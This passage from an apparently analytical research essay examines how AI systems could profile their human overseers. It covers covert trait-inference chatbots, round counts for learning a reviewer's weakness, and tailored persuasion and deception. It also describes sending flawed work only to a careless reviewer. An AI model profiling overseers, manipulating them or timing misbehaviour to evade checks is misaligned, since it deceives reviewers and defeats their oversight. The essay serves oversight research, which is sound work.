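If the two experiments are comparable, about twelve times as many questions produced only about 1.6 times as much information per trait. The comparison is rough because the models and questionnaires differed and the interview wasn't designed to reveal personality. An interviewer trying to assess personality might have learned more in two hours.

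Much of the interview was also redundant. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. An interviewer who stopped after 24 minutes might not do as well, because a random fifth of a long interview still covers many subjects. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which removed people's own wording, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model was therefore relying mainly on what people said, and hardly at all on how they said it. For 200 of the participants, the model judged that the interview directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

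The interviews were much less useful for predicting what people did with money. Participants played five games, including one where they decided how much of $5 to share with someone else. Within each game, the predictions correlated with people's choices at only .11 on average, while people's own choices two weeks apart correlated at .44. This result is reassuring and more relevant, because an overseer's decisions matter more than their opinions, but sharing a few dollars with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to approve an AI system's work.

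### Invented users

Staab and colleagues thought that testing a chatbot with a hidden purpose on real people would raise serious ethical concerns, so they had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and the user. One copy acted as an engaging conversation partner while secretly trying to work out the user's location, age and sex. The other played the user, based on one of 20 invented profiles, and had instructions not to reveal those facts. Over 224 conversations, the first copy guessed correctly 59.2% of the time overall (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

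As in the Reddit test, location is the most impressive result. The 224 conversations used each of 20 profiles about 11 times, so the figures are less certain than they would be with 224 different profiles.

The simulation shows that GPT-4 could keep up a conversation while pursuing a second aim. It can't show how people would respond, because a simulated user doesn't get bored, take offense or leave. The two copies of GPT-4 also have the same associations. When one invents a subtle hint that someone lives in Melbourne, it will tend to choose a hint the other would recognize, which inflates the accuracy of the guesses. On the other hand, most real people aren't trying to hide their age or city, so a chatbot might learn more from them.

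### What people disclose and what they notice

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) later tested such chatbots on 502 real people, with approval from their ethics board. They randomly assigned each person to an ordinary chatbot or to one of three kinds that sought personal details. The first kind asked outright, the second was meant to help with people's requests before asking, and the third was sympathetic and supportive.

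The researchers counted the personal facts in each conversation. Most people told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves, while each of the other three collected significantly more, most often age, hobbies and country. More than 90% of the people who talked to those three disclosed something, and more than 80% responded to every personal question. The researchers also offered people a form asking for the same kind of details in return for a more personalized chat. Only 24% disclosed anything on it, and 6% answered all of it.

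People's reactions depended on the chatbot's manner. The sympathetic chatbot and the two blunter ones asked for personal details about equally often, but people felt the blunter two asked for too much and rated them as a greater privacy risk. One person wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer facts than the blunter ones but drew very few complaints. People trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to say they had given it false information.

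Zhan and colleagues checked some of those statements against the recruitment platform's records. Of the 61 people whose statements they could check, 57 had been honest about whether they had lied to the chatbot. Of the 40 confirmed to have given false details, 33 had talked to one of the two blunter chatbots, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one. An overseer who watches for intrusive questions would therefore probably catch a clumsy system but might well miss a tactful one.

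The trial also compared three language models from 2023 and 2024. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, collected more facts than the two smaller ones. People were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, but they didn't consider it any riskier.

The trial measured disclosure rather than inference, and its counts included false details. People could also chat for as long as they liked, so some of the difference between the chatbots may come from how long the conversations lasted.

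### Designing a better test

Anyone who repeats these experiments with a current model has to decide what to tell the participants. They may guard their answers if they know that a chatbot is studying them, but they can't fully consent without knowing. Zhan and colleagues at first said only that the study was about people's experience with a chatbot, then explained the real purpose at the end and let people withdraw along with their data. Park and colleagues told participants beforehand about the plan to build simulations of them, and promised that for 25 years they would honor requests to delete data. Full openness suits an interview, but it would spoil a test of whether people notice that a system is profiling them. Such a test needs a thorough debriefing, which should show participants the system's guesses, because they can't judge what they have given away without seeing them.

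The transcripts need protection too. Participants in the disclosure trial had agreed to let the researchers share anonymized conversations, but the researchers decided against it because they found that a few career dates and job changes might be enough to identify someone even with the names removed.

In both the Columbia and Tartu experiments, people rated their own personalities straight after the chat. Someone who has just spent 15 rounds talking about being shy may rate themselves as shyer than they would have the day before, which would make the model look more accurate. Collecting the ratings a week or two earlier would avoid this.

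A passive control group should talk to the same model for the same number of rounds, but without questions designed to reveal their traits. A third group could answer a fixed list of personal questions, which would show how much the system gains by adapting its questions to each person. For a single trait, the study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an r of .44 and one of .12, and about 1,450 per group to detect the difference between .22 and .12.

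With a fixed number of rounds, researchers can also cut each transcript off after one round, two rounds and so on, and score every version. That would show how quickly accuracy rises, since the published averages only give accuracy after 15 rounds. Peters has made the data from the Columbia experiment public, so other researchers could do this without recruiting new participants.

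## Estimating how many rounds are needed

Nobody has published how many rounds a model needs to learn a particular trait of an overseer. The closest experiments report accuracy after a fixed amount of text, such as 15 rounds of chat or a two-hour interview. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can be used to estimate the number of rounds from how much each answer reveals. These estimates are illustrative because they rest on assumed figures, and they are most useful for seeing which assumptions change the number most.

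### How much one answer reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a trait has several possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A yes-or-no trait at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. At 95% confidence the entropy is 0.29 bits, and at complete certainty it is zero.

Suppose a system is trying to find out whether a code reviewer approves work without reading it closely, and half of all reviewers do. It asks a question to which 70% of careless reviewers answer "yes" and 70% of careful ones answer "no". Either answer raises the system's confidence in one of the two possibilities from 50% to 70%. This reduces its uncertainty, measured as entropy, by 0.12 bits, from 1 bit to 0.88.

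The average reduction is the mutual information between the trait and the answer:

mutual information = H(trait) − average H(trait, given the answer)

The information an answer gives about a trait is zero if the two are unrelated, and it can never exceed the entropy of the answer, so an answer that everyone gives reveals nothing.

Expected information gain is the same quantity, calculated before the question is asked and based on the conversation so far. Because the person hasn't answered yet, the system calculates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is.

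This weighting can make a question a poor choice even if one of its answers would be conclusive. Suppose 10% of careless reviewers would admit to approving code unread, and no careful reviewer would say they do this. A "yes" would prove that a reviewer is careless, but only one reviewer in twenty would give that answer. The expected gain is 0.05 bits, less than half that of the vaguer question.

The gain also shrinks as the system becomes more certain. If it is already 90% sure that the reviewer is careless, the question that provided 0.12 bits provides only 0.04. A conversation therefore has diminishing returns even if the person stays equally open throughout.

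### Choosing the next question

In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) turned expected information gain into a working method. They treated knowing a person as being able to predict that person's answers to other questions. They did this rather than define the trait itself because nobody knows how to write a formula for something like a person's political outlook.

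They trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on sequences of questions and answers, each from one person, so that it learned which answers tend to go together. For a new person, the trained model repeats three steps:

1. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is and how that answer would change its predictions about a set of target questions.
2. It asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the targets most.
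3. It adds the person's actual answer to the text it has read and updates its predictions.

This procedure looks only one question ahead. If answers have diminishing returns, it provably gains at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the information that the best possible set of questions would provide. Planning several questions ahead took more computing but did better in every comparison.

For opinions, the researchers used 1,498 multiple-choice political questions that Americans had answered in surveys. In each of 10,000 trials, the model could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the same person's answers to five others. After four questions, it was right 59.9% of the time. A trained model that chose questions resembling the targets was right 50.2% of the time, and untrained Llama with random questions was right 40.9% of the time. Neither comparison was with a method that always gives the most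 common answer to each question, so it is unclear how much of the 59.9% accuracy depends on information about the individual.

Choosing the questions instead of asking random ones helped about five times as much when fewer than 30% of people shared a person's answer as it did across all answers. The model can often guess a common opinion even from random questions. Adaptive questioning therefore matters most for an overseer whose views are unusual for their group, because a guess based on a stereotype would be wrong.

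The method works only if the model predicts answers well, because a model that predicts them badly will pick the wrong questions. Wang and colleagues also tried it on untrained Llama in a game of twenty questions, where it lowered accuracy on the hardest targets by almost 15% compared with choosing questions at random. After training, larger models did better in the same game. Accuracy after four questions rose from 52% with GPT-2, a model from 2019, to 74% with Llama.

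The target doesn't have to be a personality trait or an opinion. With records of past reviews, a developer could make the target an overseer's next decision. The system would then learn whatever helps predict approval, without labeling the underlying trait.

### How many questions adaptive tests save

Psychologists have long used the same idea in computerized adaptive tests. They know from earlier test-takers how high on a trait someone usually has to be to agree with each statement, and how well the statement distinguishes people just above that level from people just below it. The program starts with an estimate near the middle of the scale, updates it after each answer, and picks the statement that is most informative at the new estimate. It stops when the margin of error is small enough.

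*Development of a computerized adaptive test to assess entrepreneurial personality* describes a test that needed an average of 16 questions from a bank of 120. In *Procedures to Develop a Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Luo, Cai and Tu (2020) built a bank of 85 questions on narcissistic personality. They simulated an adaptive test using answers 1,013 students had already given, and it also reached its target precision with significantly fewer questions.

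Comparing adaptive questioning with asking a whole question bank overstates its savings, because a well-chosen short form would also save many questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison, with questions chosen at random. They simulated users with preferences about how an AI explains things, such as a formal tone or real-world examples. Their program first learned which preferences go together, then asked about one preference at a time. Five questions chosen adaptively worked as well as six chosen at random.

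Learning which preferences go together mattered far more. Without that information, the program did little better than assuming everyone had average preferences, even after many questions. That assumption was hard to beat because it scored between 72 and 82 without any questions, on a scale where 100 means perfect knowledge of a user's preferences. Five adaptive questions raised the score to between 77 and 87. A system with a lot of information about reviewers in general starts with a similar advantage before it exchanges any messages with one.

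The 16 questions are also a useful benchmark for an overseer. They are direct questions about one trait, and the people answering know they are taking a test. A system that has to hide its purpose will usually need more rounds. Reliability estimates for the BFI-10, the ten-question personality form, suggest that one direct answer should correlate with a person's true level at roughly .5 to .7. That is higher than the correlation GPT-4 achieved in 15 rounds of indirect questions.

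### Example: a yes-or-no trait

In the example of the reviewer who may or may not be careless, suppose every answer matches the trait 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1. The odds are 12.7 to 1 when one kind of answer leads the other by three, and 29.6 to 1 when it leads by four, so the system can stop at a lead of four.

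The system needs 8 or fewer answers for half of all people, but the average is slightly above 9 because one person in ten needs more than 16. In about 3% of cases, the system stops with the wrong conclusion. With a fixed list of equally good questions, it would need 15 answers for the majority of them to point to the right conclusion 95% of the time, so most of the saving comes from varying when it stops.

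The count depends heavily on how informative the answers are:

| How often an answer matches the trait | Bits per answer at even odds | Average answers to reach 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 9.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 37 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 136 |

If accuracy per round falls from 70% to 60%, the number of rounds needed quadruples. The word "wine" on a dating profile provides about a hundredth of a bit of information about the writer's sex, which puts it near the bottom of the table, but a reply contains many words and so may provide more.

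Rare traits take longer too. If only one reviewer in twenty is careless, the odds start at 19 to 1 against. The system needs a lead of seven to be 95% sure, which takes 17 or 18 answers on average when the reviewer is careless.

### Example: one trait out of 32

A system may start without a specific trait to look for. Suppose each person has exactly one of 32 equally likely weaknesses, such as impatience or deference to experts. Identifying a person's weakness takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, so five yes-or-no questions would be enough if people always answered accurately.

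If each answer is right only 70% of the time, it can provide at most 0.12 bits, so the system needs at least

5 / 0.12 ≈ 42 answers

Accepting 95% confidence lowers the minimum to about 38. Reaching either minimum would require every question to split the remaining possibilities evenly and no answer to repeat earlier information. Real questions about people rarely meet either condition, so the actual number would be higher.

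### Example: a trait that comes in degrees

For a trait such as extraversion, the aim is a high correlation between the system's guesses and people's measured scores. Suppose that each round gives a separate noisy reading of the trait. Let the trait have a variance of 1 and the error in one reading a variance of e. Averaging n independent readings reduces the error variance to e/n, so

r² = 1 / (1 + e/n)

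which rearranges to

r² / (1 − r²) = n / e

The left-hand side therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This is another form of the formula for lengthening a questionnaire.

Peters and two colleagues found an average r of .443 after 15 rounds when GPT-4 was seeking personality information, so the left-hand side is 0.244. For an r of .7, it is 0.961, which is 3.93 times as large, so reaching that r would take about 3.93 × 15 = 59 rounds. The same calculation gives the other figures.

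| What the chatbot was doing | r after 15 rounds | Rounds for r = .7 | Rounds for r = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking personality information | .443 | 59 | 262 |
| Getting acquainted | .218 | About 290 | About 1,280 |
| Assisting | .117 | About 1,040 | About 4,610 |

An estimate places a person on the correct side of the average about 75% of the time when r is .7, and about 86% of the time when r is .9. The median participant took 19 minutes to complete the 15 rounds and the questionnaires that followed. At that pace, 59 rounds would take about an hour and a quarter, and 1,040 would take about 22 hours.

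### Errors that more rounds do not remove

These figures assume that each round's error is independent of the others, so the errors gradually cancel out. But if a model judges someone to be shy based on a stereotype, it will probably read the next reply the same way. Earlier results allow a rough test of the assumption.

| Longer test | r if errors were independent | r measured |
|---|---|---|
| Matšenas and colleagues, at 100 messages | .79 | .46 |
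| Park and colleagues, about 180 questions | .86 | .56 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 3,000 words instead of 1,000 | .36 | .22 at most |

The first two predictions start from the .443 in the Columbia experiment, and the third from the best result with 1,000 words. People in the study by Matšenas and colleagues sent 20 to 200 messages, so 100 is only an example, but even 20 should have produced an r of .50. The interviews that Zhu and colleagues used allow the cleanest comparison because the people were the same at each length.

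The first two comparisons are rough because they combine results from different studies. Still, all three results fall well short of the prediction, as we would expect if errors don't average out.

A more realistic formula includes an error that stays the same in every round, with variance c:

r² = 1 / (1 + c + e/n)

r can then never exceed 1/√(1 + c), however many rounds there are. Fitting this formula to the r of .443 after 15 rounds and .56 after about 180 questions gives a limit of about .58. The system would reach an r of .5 after about 32 rounds and .55 after about 108, but would never reach .7.

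Two results from different experiments can't establish where the limit is, and a better model might make fewer repeated errors. But the calculation does show that even an unlimited number of rounds may not be enough for some traits and some systems. Part of the limit also comes from the questionnaire, whose own errors would make an r of .9 close to the highest possible correlation.

*RealCompanion* (2026) looks at much longer histories, using real conversations from ten people. Descriptions of people's personas were no more accurate for those with longer histories. But the answer key was seriously flawed, because the program that wrote it read only the first 14,000 characters of its supporting evidence. For four of the ten people, the key kept only two to six of the 18 to 20 personality dimensions that had evidence. The result therefore does little to show whether longer histories stop being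 useful.

Errors average out much better in a related task for which researchers have measured how many questions are needed. *Forty Questions* (2026) tests whether one-word answers reveal which language model gave them. Asking forty different questions identified the model 92.5% of the time, and asking twenty questions twice each did so 90.7% of the time. Accuracy also depended on how the answers were combined. A method that calculated how likely each model was to give all forty answers was right 92% of the time, while one that counted matches with each model's most common answers was right 76% of the time.

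People would notice a repeated question and remember what they said, so repeats would provide less information. The method also needs a record of how each candidate usually answers, which makes it closer to recognizing a returning overseer than to inferring a stranger's traits.

### What shortens the count

Open questions can reveal much more than yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, while a reply that mentions the city where someone lives may provide eight or more. People also mention facts that nobody asked about. If an overseer writes freely, the minimum of 42 answers in the second example no longer applies.

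One reply can also be evidence about several traits. GPT-4 rated all five personality traits from the same 15 rounds, rather than needing 15 for each. A system that can use any of several weaknesses needs even fewer rounds. If a person could have ten exploitable traits, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming clear within 15 rounds, there is a 65% chance that at least one will become clear.

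If a model recognizes a well-published overseer from one long message, the count for many traits could fall to a single round.

Memory across sessions lets a system add up small amounts of evidence. An overseer who exchanges five messages a day with a system reaches 59 rounds in 12 working days, but a system without this memory never gets past five. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests how well 54 models predict people's preferences as they get more information about them. Records of what people did improved the predictions more than written descriptions of those people. Even with a person's full history, a description and insights taken from a survey, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 73.2% of the questions correctly.

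A system also needs fewer rounds if it has many overseers and has to understand only one of them. In the yes-or-no example, the system is already 95% confident about a quarter of people after four answers. With ten overseers who each give four answers, there is a 94% chance that it is that confident about at least one. An organization that bases its risk estimate on its average reviewer will therefore overestimate how many rounds a system needs to learn about its most transparent one.

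### What lengthens the count

Evasive answers can increase the number of answers needed by more than their share suggests. Suppose that half of an overseer's answers are evasive and no more informative than a coin toss. If the system can identify and ignore them, it needs about twice as many answers, or 19 instead of 9 in the yes-or-no example. If the evasive answers sound like the others, the match rate falls from 70% to 60% and the average number needed rises to 37. Consistent lies instead lead the system to assign high confidence to the wrong conclusion.

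People also answer inconsistently unintentionally, because their mood changes, they misread questions or they hurry. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users lack this noise, so an estimate of the number of rounds based on such users will usually be too low.

The number of rounds needed also depends on how much the overseer can say in each one. Someone who can only click "approve" or "reject" reveals at most one bit per round. If they approve 95% of the time, the limit falls to 0.29 bits, and most of that is probably about the quality of the work rather than the person. An overseer who explains each decision in a paragraph can reveal more than one bit per round.

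Users' messages can get shorter over time. *PAIR* (2026) reports that in a two-week trial of a chatbot that responds to people's emotions, users wrote about 4% fewer characters per message each day, a total drop of more than 40%, though they used the chatbot about as often. Some had learned to be concise, and one shared less after getting repetitive advice. Shorter messages don't always contain less information, since another participant learned to state emotions outright. But an estimate of the rounds needed that is based on the first day's messages could be too low for the second week.

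### How well current models choose questions

The estimates also depend on whether the model asks useful questions. Several 2026 tests suggest that models often don't, although none measures how well a model profiles people.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed important details from real requests to an AI assistant and gave the vague versions to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models asked for the missing information in less than 11% of cases and otherwise answered straight away. This is more a habit than a lack of ability, since instructing one open model to ask questions raised its rate from about 2% to 38–47%, and further training raised it to 88–91%. If an AI system rarely asks questions, its overseer can't conclude that it would be bad at asking them.

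*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with up to four missing facts. The models nearly always recognized that something was missing, but they had more trouble asking the right questions and underestimated how many facts they needed. In logic puzzles that lacked two facts, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model identified the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, and models often answered before they had enough information.

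In a game of twenty questions, the models' uncertainty fell quickly at first and then levelled off. They could rule out most possibilities but had trouble telling similar ones apart. A system profiling an overseer might likewise learn what sort of person they are within a few rounds, then make slow progress on the details that distinguish them from their colleagues. Given the same completed game, stronger models were also better at naming the target, so a stronger model could need fewer rounds even if its questions were no better.

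*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao et al., 2026) tested how well eight models choose questions about world events. The models proposed smaller questions whose answers should help to forecast a larger one, such as whether a recession is coming. The study then measured how far prediction-market prices moved when each answer became known. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments instead. Predicting which news will matter is probably harder than choosing a question for someone who can answer at once, so this result is weak evidence about the number of rounds needed. But scores correlated strongly with general ability across the eight models (r = .90), and newer models are already more capable than those tested. A count based on GPT-4's questions, like the 59 rounds above, may therefore be too high for a current model, although repeated errors raise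 the true number.

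## Judging whether a known trait can be exploited

A system that knows something about an overseer doesn't necessarily gain from it. If the same message is the most likely to win approval from anxious and calm people alike, knowing who is anxious changes nothing. The gain is therefore a difference:

gain from knowing a trait = influence with the knowledge − influence without it

Influence can be any measured effect on decisions, such as the share of people who approve a proposal. A trait is exploitable if the difference is above zero when the system makes the best use of its information.

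Suppose that half of a group is cautious and half is bold, and that a system has two arguments for the same proposal.

| | Cautious people persuaded | Bold people persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 60% | 50% |
| Argument B | 40% | 60% |

A system that can't tell the two kinds of people apart does best by giving everyone argument A, which persuades 55% of them. A system that knows everyone's trait can give argument B to the bold ones and persuade 60% overall. Knowing the trait perfectly adds only five percentage points because argument A already works on most of the same people.

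A system that has to guess the trait gains even less from tailoring. If its guesses are equally accurate for both kinds of people, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time before tailoring beats giving everyone argument A. After 15 rounds of chat meant to draw out their personalities, GPT-4 could correctly place people above or below average about 65% of the time, which would not be accurate enough for tailoring to help in this example.

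### Why lasting deception may need a picture of the listener

*Language Models Model Us* bases its case for concern on trust. Users stop trusting an AI system if it says something they find unbelievable. To deceive someone for a long time, a system has to avoid this repeatedly, which is very difficult without knowing what the person is like and what they already believe. Eggsyntax compares this to a long con, in which one implausible claim can permanently end the victim's trust. On this view, a person's age or sex matters much less than how credulous they are, how much they trust the system and what they believe.

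Small gains add up in a long deception. Suppose each false claim has a 2% chance of arousing suspicion, and knowing the listener cuts this to 0.5%. An experiment with a single message would need thousands of people to detect the difference. But over 50 claims, the chance of never arousing suspicion rises from 36% to 78%.

Most experiments on persuasion use one message or one short conversation, so they don't test this argument directly. Tailoring could add little to one message and still add a lot to a deception that lasts for months. The argument also doesn't apply to false claims that almost everyone would believe, such as a report that a task succeeded when nobody can see that it failed, because a system doesn't need to know its listener to make those claims convincing.

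### Experiments with tailored and untailored messages

Researchers can measure the gain from knowing a trait only by comparing a tailored message with a good untailored one. Few had done so by late 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tailored messages to individuals.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals to suit a particular personality, moral outlook or attitude to risk. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Most tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone ad written for extraverts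 to one written for introverts, but they might have liked an ad that wasn't tailored to personality just as much.

Only the last experiment included ordinary ads. The researchers invited back 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote ads tailored to each person's most unusual trait. Participants said how much they would pay for each product but didn't spend any money. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. For sneakers the difference was $5 on a scale up to $150, which could be due to chance. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the two effects were similar (0.24 and 0.17 standard deviations), so the experiment doesn't show that ads for trips are easier to tailor than ads for shoes.

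*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports on 900 people who each debated a social or political question for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants' odds of moving toward agreement with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a person without them. This figure combines the benefit of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 already had over people.

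Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported a significant difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in that calculation. They now estimate that the facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. If half of the participants would have reached some level of agreement without tailoring, a 49% increase in the odds would raise that share to 60%. The gain could therefore be large, but the experiment was too small to establish that tailoring had any effect.

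Larger experiments on politics have found little or no gain from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues, using up to nine facts about each reader's background and politics. Messages based on correct facts moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 for untailored messages. This overall difference could be due to chance, but the untailored messages were significantly better on sanctions on China and support for NATO. Tailoring to nine facts worked no better than tailoring to one. Messages tailored to incorrect facts moved opinions by 3.1 points.

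*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of single messages, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some models received the person's opinion and their reasons for it before the chat, and others had been trained to use those along with nine personal facts. Across these methods, personalization added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. The average shift was 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of it.

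Other changes to the models mattered much more. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, so knowing about the person made about as much difference as one or two more claims. The claims did not have to be true, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

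Knowing the listener could be worth more than the 0.43 points, because even a model that received no information beforehand could read the person's replies and adapt to them. GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more in conversation than with a fixed message. Some of that difference may reflect what it learned from the replies, and some may reflect having more time to present evidence, but the experiment can't separate the two.

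Results from 2025 and 2026 are also mixed. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial American issues. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worst in both studies.

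The experiment closest to an overseer's work is by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for an imaginary city's flood barriers. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' recommendation. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. When the assistant had a neutral tone, the analogies made it less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A friendlier tone cancelled out most of this loss. Neither the analogies nor the friendlier tone had a detectable effect on whether people approved the budget.

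| Experiment | What the model knew | Gain over an untailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | One personality trait | $117 on a $2,000 scale |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers | One personality trait | $5 on a $150 scale, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six background facts | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine background facts | −1.4 points, not significant |
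| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine other facts | 0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | Job or studies, and hobbies | −7 points of confidence, no detectable effect on decisions |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Tailoring looks powerful compared with a message written for someone else, but much weaker compared with a good message written for everyone. It can also take up space that the argument needs. In the flood-barrier experiment, references to people's backgrounds added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the budget.

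Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, an article about work by Teeny and Matz, points out that studies also differ in the traits they use. Some tailor messages to demographics, and others to personality or moral views. Demographics are only a rough guide to what someone will find convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what people in a group believe, or assume they all hold the group's most common view. Either error would produce a message that fits a stereotype better than it fits the reader.

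Personality may be a better basis for tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, two groups of 440 and 804 people rated real political ads from Facebook, and they found an ad more persuasive when it suited their own level of openness. This again compares better matches with worse ones. Teeny and Matz objected that the failure of demographic tailoring doesn't show that personalization is useless, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one set of instructions, and they expected others to find gains.

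The topic limits how much any message can change people's views. Nearly everyone in the microtargeting experiment already supported renewable energy, so no version of the message had much effect. In the debates, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was no longer statistically significant on topics where people held strong views.

Tailoring a message also affects people's ratings of it more than it affects their decisions. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on how persuasive people thought an ad was than on what they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. Oversight is concerned with people's decisions, so studies that measure ratings probably overstate the danger of tailoring.

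In all the experiments in the table, the models received self-reported traits. A system that infers traits will get some of them wrong, and messages tailored to the wrong trait can do worse than generic ones. With the same model and method, the gain from inferred traits should therefore be smaller than the gains in the table. A newer model might make better use of the same facts, though GPT-5.4, which is much newer than GPT-4, gained nothing from them in the flood-barrier experiment.

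### Gaps in knowledge

Gaps in an overseer's knowledge may matter more than their personality. A personality trait can make an argument somewhat more or less appealing, but a gap in knowledge can prevent the overseer from noticing a false claim or an omission.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a persuader gains from knowing what someone knows and wants. In the game it uses, a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the other player doesn't know four of them. Telling the other player everything leads them to choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to select what to reveal. In some games, the persuader could see what the other player knew and valued. In the rest, it had to ask or guess. The table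 shows how often OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, succeeded.

| Other player | Knowledge and values hidden | Knowledge and values shown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that decides only on the facts and its set values | 6% | 65% | 59 points |
| People playing a role with set values | 51% | 66% | 15 points, not significant |
| People with their own views | 43% | 94% | 51 points |

These gains are far larger than those from demographics or personality, but the evidence for the last one is shaky. It comes from comparing 17 successes in 18 games with 10 in 23, after the researchers excluded more than half of all games, mostly because people's first choices didn't fit their survey answers. With looser exclusions, the difference was no longer significant. The game also reveals the other player's knowledge and values together, so the result can't show how much each contributes. And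 because the game is designed to reward selective disclosure, knowing the other player is more useful than in an ordinary discussion.

The column with hidden information is evidence that influence doesn't always require knowing what the listener knows or wants. With human players, o3 asked less than one question per game about either, yet it succeeded about half the time. It mostly gave them a lot of information, and people sometimes volunteered what they were looking for. The same approach failed against the program, which changed its choice only when the right facts came up. Human persuaders, who asked the program more questions and revealed less, succeeded 29% of the time.

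An overseer who decides strictly on the evidence is more like the program than like the other players. Such a person is generally harder to influence, but a system could gain the most from knowing exactly which facts they lacked.

A gap in knowledge can also show up much sooner than a personality trait. Someone who asks how a plan would affect public trust reveals in one message that they don't know. Some gaps close as soon as the person gets an answer, but others, such as a code reviewer's unfamiliarity with encryption, last for years and count as traits just as much as extraversion does.

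*Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which the effect of deceptive arguments written by a language model depended on how much people knew about the topic and how involved they were in it.

### Knowing whom to treat differently

A system can also use a trait to decide when to behave badly, without tailoring its arguments. Suppose nine out of ten reviewers check 90% of the work they receive, the tenth checks 10%, and a check always finds a flaw if there is one. If a system submits flawed work to a reviewer chosen at random, the reviewer will catch it 82% of the time. If the system knows who the careless reviewer is and submits flawed work only to that person, the figure falls to 10%. Persuasion experiments can't detect this gain, because they require the model to try to persuade everyone it talks to.

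*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce such selective behavior without anyone intending it. The researchers trained Llama 3 to get positive feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do. Most rated responsible advice highly, but a minority, described as easily led or overly dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged them.

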